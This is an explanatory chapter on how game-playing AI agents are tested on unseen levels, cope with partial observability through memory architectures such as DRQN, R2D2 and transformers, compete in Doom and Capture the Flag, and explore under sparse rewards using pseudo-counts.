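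### How much can an agent learn from two levels?

The 2018 learning track gave agents two practice levels per game, compared with the thousands that Procgen agents need. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, examined which levels work best. They trained three versions of A2C on one or two levels for 50 million frames and tested them on all five levels of the game. These are the percentages of plays that the ordinary version won:

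| Game | Trained on levels | Wins on those levels | Wins on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Command | 1 and 2 | 100, 100 | 0, 2, 100 |
| Aliens | 1 and 2 | 97, 97 | 22, 0, 3 |
| Zelda | 1 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Zelda | 1 and 5 | 72, 77 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Seaquest | 1 and 2 | 88, 82 | 70, 15, 10 |
| Seaquest | 1 and 4 | 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

Missile Command involves no chance, and the agents apparently memorised a route through each training level. (The 100% on its fifth level isn't evidence of skill, because the player can't lose there.) The second level of Zelda has three types of enemy that move at random in different ways, and agents trained on it learned almost nothing. Balla and colleagues conclude that some randomness helps an agent cope with new levels, while too much prevents it from learning. Their evidence that some randomness helps is weak, because Aliens and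 Missile Command differ in much besides randomness and the agents did badly on new levels of both.

The effect of level choice in Seaquest is clearer because the game and the algorithm stayed the same. The player steers a submarine, avoids fish and collects divers. Bringing four divers to the surface together earns 1,000 points. Divers appear five times as often on the fourth level, so an agent that trains there discovers the reward more easily and keeps collecting divers on other levels. However, the perfect result excludes one of three training runs, in which the agent failed to learn.

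A higher score also does not always mean more wins. After training on Seaquest levels 1 and 4, a version of A2C that rescales its rewards got the highest scores on four of the five levels, but it won only 74% of its plays, while the other two versions won all of theirs. The submarine only has to survive to win, and the game gives no reward for surviving.

### The Retro Contest: a million steps on each new level

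OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest let agents practise on the test levels for a limited time. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, using 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games. Agents could train freely on 47 of them, but had one million steps, or about 18 and a half hours of play, on each of the other 11.

An agent earns up to 9,000 points in proportion to how far it gets toward the right-hand end of a level, and up to 1,000 more for speed, though it would have to finish instantly to get the full bonus. The final score is the average over every episode in the million steps, so an agent that plays well only at the end of its practice still gets a low score. Some levels also require the agent to run left for a while and lose points before it can advance, which traps a simple learner.

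The researchers tested PPO and Rainbow, the improved version of DQN, in two ways. One version started from scratch on each test level. The "joint" version first trained a single network on all 47 training levels and then continued learning on the test level. OpenAI later ran some of these baselines on the 11 new levels that professional designers made for the contest's final:

| Agent | Original test levels | Contest final |
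|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 3,498 |
| Joint Rainbow | 2,969 | 3,843 |
| Joint PPO | 3,128 | 4,070 |
| Contest winner | | 4,692 |
| People | 7,438 | |

Training on other levels doubled PPO's score, so some of what it learned there was useful on new levels, but it made little difference to Rainbow. JERK, a program that ignores the screen and replays its best button sequences, much like the Brute on Atari, scored 1,904 on the original levels and beat PPO without the extra training. The four human players had two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level. This was far less practice than the agents had, though the players were presumably already familiar with platform games.

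According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 229 teams submitted agents. The winner, Dharmaraja, used joint PPO with colour images, a few more button combinations and an extra reward for reaching new screens. It scored 4,692 points, 15% more than the joint PPO baseline but less than half the theoretical maximum. The runner-up scored 4,446 with a tuned version of Rainbow that started from scratch on each level, so an agent could place high without experience of other Sonic levels. The human score comes from different levels, which may have been harder, since all three baselines tested on both sets scored lower on them.

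### AI GameStore: two minutes with no practice

Recent tests give entrants no practice, because the entrants are models that already know a great deal. Ying and colleagues also found a new way to supply games for AI GameStore, a set of 100 simplified remakes of popular games. They had a language model write each game from a description of the original. A person then played it and asked for changes until it worked. The whole process took about half an hour per game.

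Each of 106 people played ten of the games once. The models received a description of the game, recent screenshots and their own notes. The game paused after every second of play while the models chose five short lists of actions for the next second. Including the pauses, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as the people.

In early 2026, the best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score, but results varied widely between games. The models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games and 10–30% on most of the rest. The average is geometric, so very low scores reduce it sharply, and any score below 1% counts as 1%. A model that scored 20% on two games and nothing on a third would average $(20 \times 20 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or about 7.4%, compared with 13.7% for an ordinary average with the same minimum. The models did worst in games that require memory, planning or working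 out unfamiliar rules.

### ARC-AGI-3: no instructions and no stated goal

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently an agent learns a new skill, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of selecting a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to work out both by trying things.

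Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers leave out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They assume only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals.

They also check that each game is different enough from the others. Two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions were 100 lines each, a joint solution of 100 lines or fewer would be a warning sign.

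The score depends on action efficiency, which compares the number of actions a player needs to complete each level the first time it plays a game with a human baseline. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. An agent can therefore score badly by failing levels or by solving them with a lot of trial and error. To beat the benchmark, it has to match human efficiency on average across a private set of games.

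A preview contest in 2025 had looser rules and used three public and three private games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that agents were ranked by levels completed, with the number of actions as a tiebreaker. Each agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a private game, about a tenth of the practice steps allowed on a Retro Contest level.

An agent that learns from scratch is at a severe disadvantage here. The foundation runs a million steps of random play to check that random actions never complete a level other than the tutorial. If completing a level is the only reward, an agent that starts with random actions will have almost nothing to learn from after the tutorial.

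At launch in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. Eight months later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he reported 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the same setup. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, though the setup may account for some of that result.

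This rise closed the large gap between people and machines that the test was built to show. It is unclear from the scores alone how much of the rise came from better reasoning about new games in general and how much from training on games of this type. The foundation had seen such training affect its two earlier tests, which used puzzles about coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in one of these puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The foundation concluded that private test tasks need to differ in kind from the public examples, because developers can generate millions of tasks similar to the public ones and train on them.

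### What each contest gives its entrants

"Unseen" covers rather different conditions in these contests:

| Contest | What is new | Rules | Simulator | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVGAI planning | whole games | no | yes | none |
| GVGAI learning, 2017 | whole games | no | no | five minutes per game |
| GVGAI learning, 2018 | levels | no | no | unlimited, on two levels per game |
| Retro Contest | levels | no | no | a million steps per level, all scored |
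| AI GameStore | whole games | a description | no | none |
| ARC-AGI-3 | whole games | no | no | none, and every action counts |

The GVGAI planners are the only entrants that had a simulator when playing entirely new games. Luo and colleagues treat GVGAI as algorithm reuse, because the search method stays the same while the game changes. This is a form of generality, but it requires someone to supply an accurate simulator for each new game.

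The Retro Contest and ARC-AGI-3 both count an agent's poor early play against it. Schaul and colleagues had warned that this gives agents a reason to avoid risky experiments. But this scoring also penalizes agents that succeed only through enormous amounts of trial and error, which a score based on final performance would not do. For a test of how quickly an agent learns, that benefit seems to outweigh the drawback.

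Knowing a game's rules can help an agent about as much as having a simulator, at least on a small sample of games. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) translated VGDL rules into English and gave them to nine language models, along with a text map of the current position. The models had no simulator and no memory of earlier moves. OLETS played the same six games with a simulator but without the rules. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, and OLETS both won an average of 54% of their plays, but they did well in different games. In Boulder Dash, where falling rocks and moving enemies make timing important, OLETS won 56% and Gemini 3 Flash won none. In Sokoban, a set of box-pushing puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash won 68% and OLETS won 24%. DQN and PPO, which had neither rules nor a simulator, averaged 12% and 16%.

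## Partial observability and memory in first-person games

GVGAI gave its agents the position of every object on the grid. A player in a first-person game such as Doom sees only what is in front of the character and has to remember the rest. On an unfamiliar map, the player also has to learn where things are while playing. First-person games therefore test whether an agent can use information from earlier in the episode, which a fully visible grid does not test.

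### The belief state

*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes such games as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a set of possible observations and a rule $O(o \mid s)$ that gives the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$. The agent receives $o$ but not $s$. An action value estimated from $o$ alone can be badly wrong, because the screen may look the same whether an enemy is about to attack from behind or nobody is near.

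The ideal remedy is a belief state $b$, the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'')\,\sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator predicts how the game may have changed since the last step. The factor $O(o \mid s')$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

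Suppose a player sees an enemy enter the left of two rooms and looks away for a second. If the enemy has a 20% chance of crossing to the right room in that time, the probability of "left" falls from 1 to 0.8. The player then glances into the left room, can see only half of it, and sees nobody. The player would see nobody half the time if the enemy were in the left room, and every time if the enemy were in the right one. The probability of "left" becomes $0.8 \times 0.5 / (0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1)$, or about 0.67.

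An agent that knows its belief state needs no other memory, because the belief state contains everything from the past that matters for later choices. Few agents can compute it, though, because updating it requires the game's exact transition and observation probabilities, which a model-free agent doesn't have, and a separate probability for every possible state. Researchers instead train a network to keep a compact summary of the past and hope that it retains the information the agent needs.

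### A maze that requires memory

A T-shaped maze shows how much an agent can gain from memory. The agent starts at the foot of the T, where a sign points left or right with equal probability. It then walks 50 steps along a corridor that looks the same everywhere, and at the junction it must turn left or right. Turning the way the sign pointed earns a reward of 1, and turning the other way earns nothing.

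An agent without memory sees the same junction in both cases, so it has to turn left with the same probability $p$ whatever the sign showed. Its expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every value of $p$, and no amount of training can improve on this. An agent that remembers the sign always turns the right way and gets 1. If the sign were correct only 80% of the time, the agent's belief after reading it would be 0.8. The belief would stay there all the way down the corridor, since the walls carry no information, and the best expected reward would be 0.8.

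A poorly designed memory test can be solved without memory. Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end. If the corridor is wide, an agent can move to the side the sign indicates, then keep to whichever side it is on. At the end, it can tell which way to turn from its position, using only the current screen.

### What four frames show and what they miss

DQN's stack of four frames is a very short memory, but it is enough for Pong. If the ball is 40 pixels from the left edge in one frame and 44 in the next, it is moving right at 4 pixels per frame. Hausknecht and Stone couldn't find any game among DQN's 49 that was still partially observable given the last four frames.

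In the T-maze, the stack at the junction holds four views of the corridor, so DQN would still average 0.5. The stack would need 51 frames to include the sign. First-person games have the same problem. An enemy who slips behind the player disappears from the stack after four choices, or about a quarter of a second at 15 choices a second. To remember something from half a minute ago, the agent would need a stack of about 450 frames.

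Hausknecht and Stone blanked out each frame of Pong with probability 0.5 to make the game harder. Measuring the ball's speed takes at least two visible frames. A stack of four frames has fewer than two visible 31% of the time, while a stack of ten does only about 1% of the time.

### Recurrent networks and flickering Pong

A recurrent network carries numbers forward from one step to the next, so it doesn't need to see old frames again. The most common type in this work is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network. Each of its memory cells follows the rule

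$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

where $c_t$ is the cell's content and $g_t$ is new information. The network sets the two gates, $f_t$ and $i_t$, between 0 and 1 at every step. To solve the T-maze, it could set $i$ close to 1 at the sign to store the direction, then keep $i$ near 0 and $f$ near 1 in the corridor. Small leaks add up, however. With $f = 0.99$, about 61% of the stored value is left after 50 steps and about 1% after 450.

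Hausknecht and Stone's deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) replaces one layer of DQN with an LSTM layer and receives a single frame at a time. On flickering Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, DRQN averaged 12.1 and DQN −9.9. Some of DRQN's memory units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle, which no single frame can show.

Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, DRQN had no systematic advantage over DQN, and in Beam Rider it scored 618 to DQN's 1,686. On the ordinary versions of nine games, the two did about equally well overall, although DRQN was far better in Frostbite (2,875 to 519) and far worse in Beam Rider (3,269 to 6,923). But when both agents trained on ordinary games and then played flickering ones, DRQN kept more of its score at every level of flicker.

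These games test whether an agent can fill short gaps in what it observes, but not whether it can remember a sign it saw 50 steps earlier. A longer stack of frames can also fill those gaps.

DRQN probably couldn't learn to remember the sign in the T-maze, because its training algorithm traces each error back through only the last ten steps when it adjusts the weights. An error at the junction never reaches the moment when the agent saw the sign, so the network isn't trained to store it. Tracing errors further back slows training. Hausknecht and Stone estimated that a full training run would take more than 56 days for a network with ten stacked frames and 30 steps of tracing.

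DRQN's memory also receives only screens, whereas the Bayes update uses the agent's actions too. In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) therefore fed each past action into the LSTM along with the observation. This matters most when the action is informative, as when an agent that has just turned around can infer that the door it was facing is now behind it.

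### Stored memories and a warm-up period

Experience replay causes another problem for recurrent networks. DQN can learn from a single stored step, but a recurrent network also needs the contents of its memory at that step. DRQN started each replayed sequence with a blank memory, so during training it often estimated the value of actions without the context it would have had in play.

R2D2, the agent that reached a median of 1,921% on Atari, handles this in four steps:

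1. During play, the agent saves stretches of experience together with the contents of its memory at the start of each stretch.
2. When the algorithm replays a stretch, it loads the saved memory instead of a blank one.
3. The network has changed since then, so the saved numbers may no longer mean the same thing to it. The current network therefore runs through the opening part of the stretch without learning, which brings the memory up to date.
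4. The algorithm trains the network on the rest of the stretch.

With a stretch of 120 steps and a warm-up of 40, for instance, the network would learn from the last 80.

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, 2019) reports that R2D2 was the first agent to exceed human-level scores in 52 of the 57 Atari games. It also matched the best results on DMLab-30, a set of first-person tasks. R2D2 trained on far more experience than most earlier agents, so its results can't be attributed to memory alone.

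The saved memory can hold information from long before the training stretch begins, but the training signal covers only that stretch. At 15 choices a second, an 80-step stretch lasts a little over five seconds. If the agent sees a sign a minute before reaching the junction where it matters, the network can't learn to store that information directly from an error at the junction.

### Transformers and external memory

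A transformer, the type of network behind language models, keeps many past observations available and decides at each step how much weight to give each one. It compares a query $q$, which it computes from the present situation, with a key $k_j$ for each stored item $j$. The weight on item $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m}}$$

In the T-maze, the network could learn a query at the junction that matches the sign's key. This avoids the LSTM's gradual forgetting, because the network can access the sign directly after 5 steps or 50. Suppose the sign's match score is 5 and every view of the corridor scores 0. Among 99 corridor views, the sign gets a weight of $148/(148+99)$, or 0.60. Among 999, it gets only 0.13, so a longer delay requires a higher score. Once the sign falls outside the transformer's window, its weight is zero. A longer window requires more computation,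 since a standard transformer compares every item with every other and doubling the window quadruples the number of comparisons.

An external memory is a table of slots that the network can write to and read from. It can keep a few important items for a long time without storing every frame. But the network has to learn what to write before it is clear what will be useful, and with limited space it may overwrite an item it needs later.

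All of these designs also need a reward signal strong enough to learn from. If the agent has to make a detour to read the sign and the reward comes 450 choices later, the usual discounting makes that reward count for almost nothing at the time of the detour, so even an agent with a perfect memory may never learn that reading the sign is worthwhile.

### ViZDoom

*ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) turned the 1993 shooter Doom into a research platform. Most earlier learning agents in shooters received the positions of walls, items and enemies, but a ViZDoom agent can play from the screen image. The software runs at nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames a second, 200 times normal speed, and lets researchers design their own maps and rewards. Other researchers later used it for experiments on curiosity.

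In the first experiment, the agent stood in a rectangular room opposite a monster that didn't move. It could step left, step right or shoot. It earned 101 points for killing the monster and lost 5 for each miss and 1 for each action. A version of DQN learned this task from one frame at a time. This shows that an agent could learn from a first-person view, but it is weak evidence about memory. In a second experiment, an agent learned to move through a maze while collecting some objects and avoiding others.

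### The 2016 and 2017 Doom competitions

*ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes two contests in which agents fought each other in a deathmatch. Entrants could train their agents however they liked, including with extra maps and information from inside the game. During the contest, agents saw only the screen, which displayed their health and ammunition, and the game ran in real time at 35 frames a second. Agents were scored by "frags", the number of opponents they killed minus the number of times they killed themselves.

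Track 1 used one map that entrants knew in advance, and agents fought with rocket launchers. Track 2 used maps that nobody had seen, with a variety of weapons to find.

| Contest | Maps | Winner | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Track 1 | one known | F1 (559) | Arnold (413) | Clyde (393) |
| 2016, Track 2 | three new | IntelAct (256) | Arnold (164) | TUHO (51) |
| 2017, Track 1 | one known | Marvin (248) | Arnold2 (245) | Axon (215) |
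| 2017, Track 2 | five new | Arnold4 (275) | YanShi (273) | IntelAct (221) |

The lower scores on new maps in 2016 may partly reflect changes in weapons and map size, not just the generalisation gap. Scores from 2016 and 2017 aren't directly comparable either, because in 2017 the organisers held fewer matches and made agents wait ten seconds after each death.

The 2016 winners used different methods. F1 trained with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, first against weak opponents on small maps and then against stronger ones on larger maps. IntelAct learned to predict how each action would change measurements such as its health and ammunition, which gave it something to learn from even when it killed nobody. It chose the action whose predicted changes had the best weighted total, so its designers could change its goals by changing the weights, without retraining it.

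Arnold used one network to navigate and another, a version of DRQN, to fight. Its makers also programmed it to crouch all the time, which made many rockets miss because none of the agents could aim up or down. On the new maps of 2016, Arnold died 5 times and IntelAct 83 times. The organisers disabled crouching in 2017.

The agents improved noticeably in a year. F1 returned to Track 1 in 2017 and came fifth with 164 frags. Marvin, the new winner, first learned from recordings of human players. It took more hits than any other agent but died least often, because it kept collecting medical kits and armour.

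The agents rarely seemed to use memory. Wydmuch and colleagues saw them ignore enemies who had left their field of view, whereas a person would give chase. Arnold's recurrent network evidently wasn't enough to make it chase them. YanShi used memory more explicitly, applying a technique from robotics to map its surroundings as it moved. It came within two frags of winning, but it also had hand-written rules and a separate enemy detector, so it's hard to tell how much the map helped.

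Many agents also fired when nobody was in sight. In Track 2 in 2017, an opponent was visible for 76% of YanShi's shots and 55% of Arnold4's, compared with close to 100% for a typical human player. Some agents fired wildly at walls with certain textures, apparently because they hadn't seen those textures in training. This resembles the failures on altered Atari games, where a harmless change in appearance ruined an agent's play.

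One of the organisers could consistently beat all the 2017 agents by a wide margin, though it took some effort and concentration. This was an informal comparison with one player, but it fits the weaknesses the organisers observed. They also considered deathmatch easier than Doom's original single-player levels, where a player must find keys and switches and remember which doors they open.

### Capture the Flag: the game and the training

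DeepMind's next major shooter agent played Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams each try to take the other's flag and bring it back to their own base. Players tag opponents by hitting them with a gadget. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) generated a new map for every game, so the agent couldn't memorise where the flags were and had to find them each time. It saw an 84-by-84-pixel image covering a 90-degree view and made about 4,500 choices per game.

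A single win or loss at the end is too little to learn from. With that reward alone, the researchers' baseline agent learned nothing. Their agent, called FTW ("For The Win"), combines two levels of learning:

1. Thirty agents train at the same time, in teams of two, with teammates and opponents of similar skill. Each one uses reinforcement learning to maximise its own internal reward, which assigns a value to each of 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag.
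2. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another from the population. If the agent is the weaker one, it copies the other's network, reward values and learning settings. The program then makes small random changes to some of the values and settings, so reward values that help a team win tend to spread.

During training, the agents' reward for picking up the flag fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled.

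To compare agents, the researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess, and added up the ratings of the players on each team. If $d$ is the difference between the two totals, the first team's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

If both players on a team are rated 100 points above both opponents, $d$ is 200 and the team's chance of winning is about 76%.

Training lasted about 450,000 games, equivalent to a little over four years of continuous play.

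### A memory that runs at two speeds

The FTW agent has two LSTMs. The fast one updates at every step, and the slow one only once every 5 to 19 steps, an interval that the population also tunes. The slow network predicts the range of values that a set of internal variables $z$ should take over the next few steps. The fast network makes its own estimate of $z$ after seeing the latest screen, and the agent chooses its action from that. Training maximises

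$$\mathbb{E}[R_t] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(z_t)\,\|\,P(z_t)\big)$$

where $R_t$ is the return, $Q$ is the fast network's distribution and $P$ is the slow network's prediction. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two are apart. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it is half the squared distance between their centres, so a shift of 0.2 costs 0.02 and a shift of 2 costs 2. The fast network can react to a surprise if the extra reward is worth the cost, but otherwise it follows the slower plan. The agent also has an external memory.

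Jaderberg and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 200 facts about the game from the agent's internal state, to find out what it kept track of. The classifier for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for a baseline agent trained by self-play and 50% for guessing. After the agent had found the entrances to both bases on an indoor map, it mainly retrieved memories formed at those entrances. The entrances are sensible things to remember on a new map, and this retrieval is better evidence of useful memory than the classifier scores, since an agent may hold information without acting on it.

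### How the agents did against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in tournaments with and against FTW agents, on maps new to both. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. People did better with an agent as a teammate, but these mixed teams still had only a 5% chance of beating two agents. The agents had never trained with people, so the improvement suggests that they could work with unfamiliar partners to some extent.

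The agents had some physical advantages. They hit the target with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. But people saw a sharper picture and were much better at long range. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than people. In the version published in *Science* in 2019, agents trained with reaction times comparable to a person's still played well, according to DeepMind's *Capture the Flag*. The journalist Heinz Arnold (2019) puts that reaction time at 267 milliseconds in *AI Beats People in Team Games*.

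In a harder test, two professional games testers looked for weaknesses in the agents. On one complex map that the agents hadn't trained on, the testers won consistently after six hours. They drew maps, studied the agents' favourite routes and coordinated attacks that avoided those routes. When every game had a new map, they couldn't find a reliable strategy, and even after 12 hours of practice they won only 25% of games and drew 6%.

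Because their weights stayed fixed during these games, the agents couldn't learn that the testers were avoiding them. They could adapt to a new map within a game but not to a human plan that developed over several games. The results on generated maps are strong evidence that the agents could play new levels of Capture the Flag, but not that they could play a different shooter, or even the same game with different rules.

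### Hidden opponents in StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 show the action from above but hide enemies that the player's units can't see. Players have to scout and infer what the other side is doing from old and incomplete information. DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both used LSTMs for this and reached a very high level in 2019.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on StarCraft II's official servers. It received lists of visible units instead of pixels. DeepMind limited its view to a movable camera and capped the rate of its actions. It began by copying recorded human games, then trained against a large league of other agents. It used a separately trained network for each of the game's three races.

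OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. The agent received its information as numbers from the game's programming interface, so it didn't have to read the screen or move the view around the map.

Both agents coped with many opponents they had never faced, which is a form of generalisation. But neither could play another game without new training, and much weaker players soon learned to beat OpenAI Five.

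### When the game doesn't wait

Recent agents built on large multimodal models, which take text and images as input, start with far more knowledge than these earlier agents but are much slower. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several such models in a simple shooter, using their ordinary training and a written prompt. In the solo level, the player collects coins while turrets fire at it, and scores range from 0 to 1.

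The researchers ran the game in two ways. In the turn-based version, it paused until the model had chosen an action. In the real-time version, it moved on every 250 or 40 milliseconds whether or not the model was ready. These are the solo scores:

| Player | Typical delay | Turn-based | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
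| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Rule-based bot | none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best player when the game paused for each action, but it lost to a simple rule-based bot when the game kept running. Delay is closely related to partial observability, because a slow agent responds to a screen that has already changed. In a controlled test, adding three seconds of delay to Qwen 3.5 27B in the version with 250-millisecond steps lowered its solo score from 0.31 to 0.14.

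But some of the drop comes from the test's rules. Each action lasts one step, and the character then stands still until the next action arrives. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, Gemini acts in about one step out of 13 when steps last 250 milliseconds, and one out of 81 when they last 40 milliseconds. An agent that could issue a longer command, such as "keep walking to the door", would probably have a smaller drop in score. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores are better evidence about the effect of delay than about what current models can do.

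Memory can make the delay worse. Wang and colleagues gave two models a record of past observations and actions and let them reason in several rounds before each move. This raised Gemini's typical delay from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds in the level where four agents cooperate. Its score improved when the game paused for each move, hardly changed with 250-millisecond steps and fell with 40-millisecond steps. The score of the much faster Qwen 3.5 9B rose from 0.06 to 0.13 in the turn-based version and from 0.00 to 0.05 with 250-millisecond steps. Since the models got memory and extra reasoning together, the experiment doesn't show how much either one helped.

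Reinforcement learning can improve a fast model without adding to the delay. After 30,000 steps of PPO training on the solo level, the score of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, rose from 0.06 to 0.17 in the turn-based version, from zero to 0.14 with 250-millisecond steps, and from zero to 0.08 with 40-millisecond steps. The model still scored well below the rule-based bot, and the researchers tested it only on the level where it had trained.

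## Sparse rewards and the problem of exploration

An agent that never receives a reward can't learn what is worth remembering, however good its memory is. In most Atari games, random button presses soon earn a few points, and the agent starts learning from those. In a handful of games, random presses almost never score. One of these is Montezuma's Revenge, in which DQN and MuZero both scored zero. It became the standard test of exploration methods, which get an agent to try things it has not tried before.

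### Sparse, delayed and deceptive rewards

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, so the agent has nothing to learn from until it happens to score its first point.

A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Skiing, in which the player steers downhill through a series of gates. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the time taken, with a penalty of five seconds for each missed gate. Even random play gets this reward in every episode, but the agent has to work out which of its many actions added to its time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 1,000 choices away counts for about 0.00004 of its full size, compared with 0.90 when the factor is 0.9999.

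A deceptive reward leads the agent away from the best strategy. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for getting closer to a coffee machine and ends up in a dead end.

Montezuma's Revenge has both sparse and deceptive rewards. Its first level has six locked doors but only four keys, each of which can be used once. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that the last room lies behind two of these doors. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately.

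### The odds of succeeding by chance

Suppose a game consists of 20 choices between left and right. Only one sequence leads to the reward, and any mistake sends the player back to the start. The chance that random play gets all 20 right is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million. Including the steps in failed attempts, random play needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the reward once. Ten more choices would make this about a thousand times longer. If the game gave a point for each correct choice, the agent could learn the choices one at a time.

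In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform near the top, climbs down a ladder, jumps to a hanging rope and from there to a ledge on the right. The player then climbs down a second ladder, jumps over a rolling skull and climbs a third ladder to reach a key, which is worth 100 points. The player loses a life after a bad jump or a long fall. To leave, the player has to carry the key back up to one of two locked doors.

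According to Burda and colleagues, a random player picks up this key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. At 15 steps a second, 300,000 steps take about five and a half hours. An agent that trains for the usual 200 million frames takes 50 million steps, so it could find the key many times. Several agents with no special exploration method reliably score about 2,500. DQN may therefore score zero more because it fails to learn from rare successes than because it never has any. Later rewards are harder to find, because they can be hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play.

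### Pseudo-counts

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the agent's own learning system computes for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent learns from the sum

$$r_t = e_t + i_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the game's reward and $i_t$ is the bonus. If the game has few states, the system can count the visits $N(s)$ to each one and pay a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$. The hundredth visit then earns a tenth as much as the first.

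Simple counts are useless in Atari games because almost every screen is new in some detail. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. Their method uses a density model, a program that learns how probable each screen is from the screens it has already seen. Let $\rho$ be the probability it gives to screen $x$, and let $\rho'$ be the probability it gives to the same screen after seeing it once more. If the model kept exact counts, with $\hat{N}$ visits to $x$ out of $\hat{n}$ in total, these would be

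$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}.$$

Solving the two equations for $\hat{N}$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the screen accounts for 2 of 100 visits, $\rho = 0.02$ and $\rho' = 3/101$, and the formula gives 2, the true count. It can also give a count for a screen the agent has never seen. If the screen resembles earlier ones, the model might raise its probability only slightly, from 0.001 to 0.0012. The pseudo-count is then about 5, so the agent treats the screen as fairly familiar.

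The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$. This is 0.5 for a completely unfamiliar screen, about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100.

The researchers first checked the pseudo-counts in Freeway. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side of the road was almost zero on the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings, although it was a fraction of that number.

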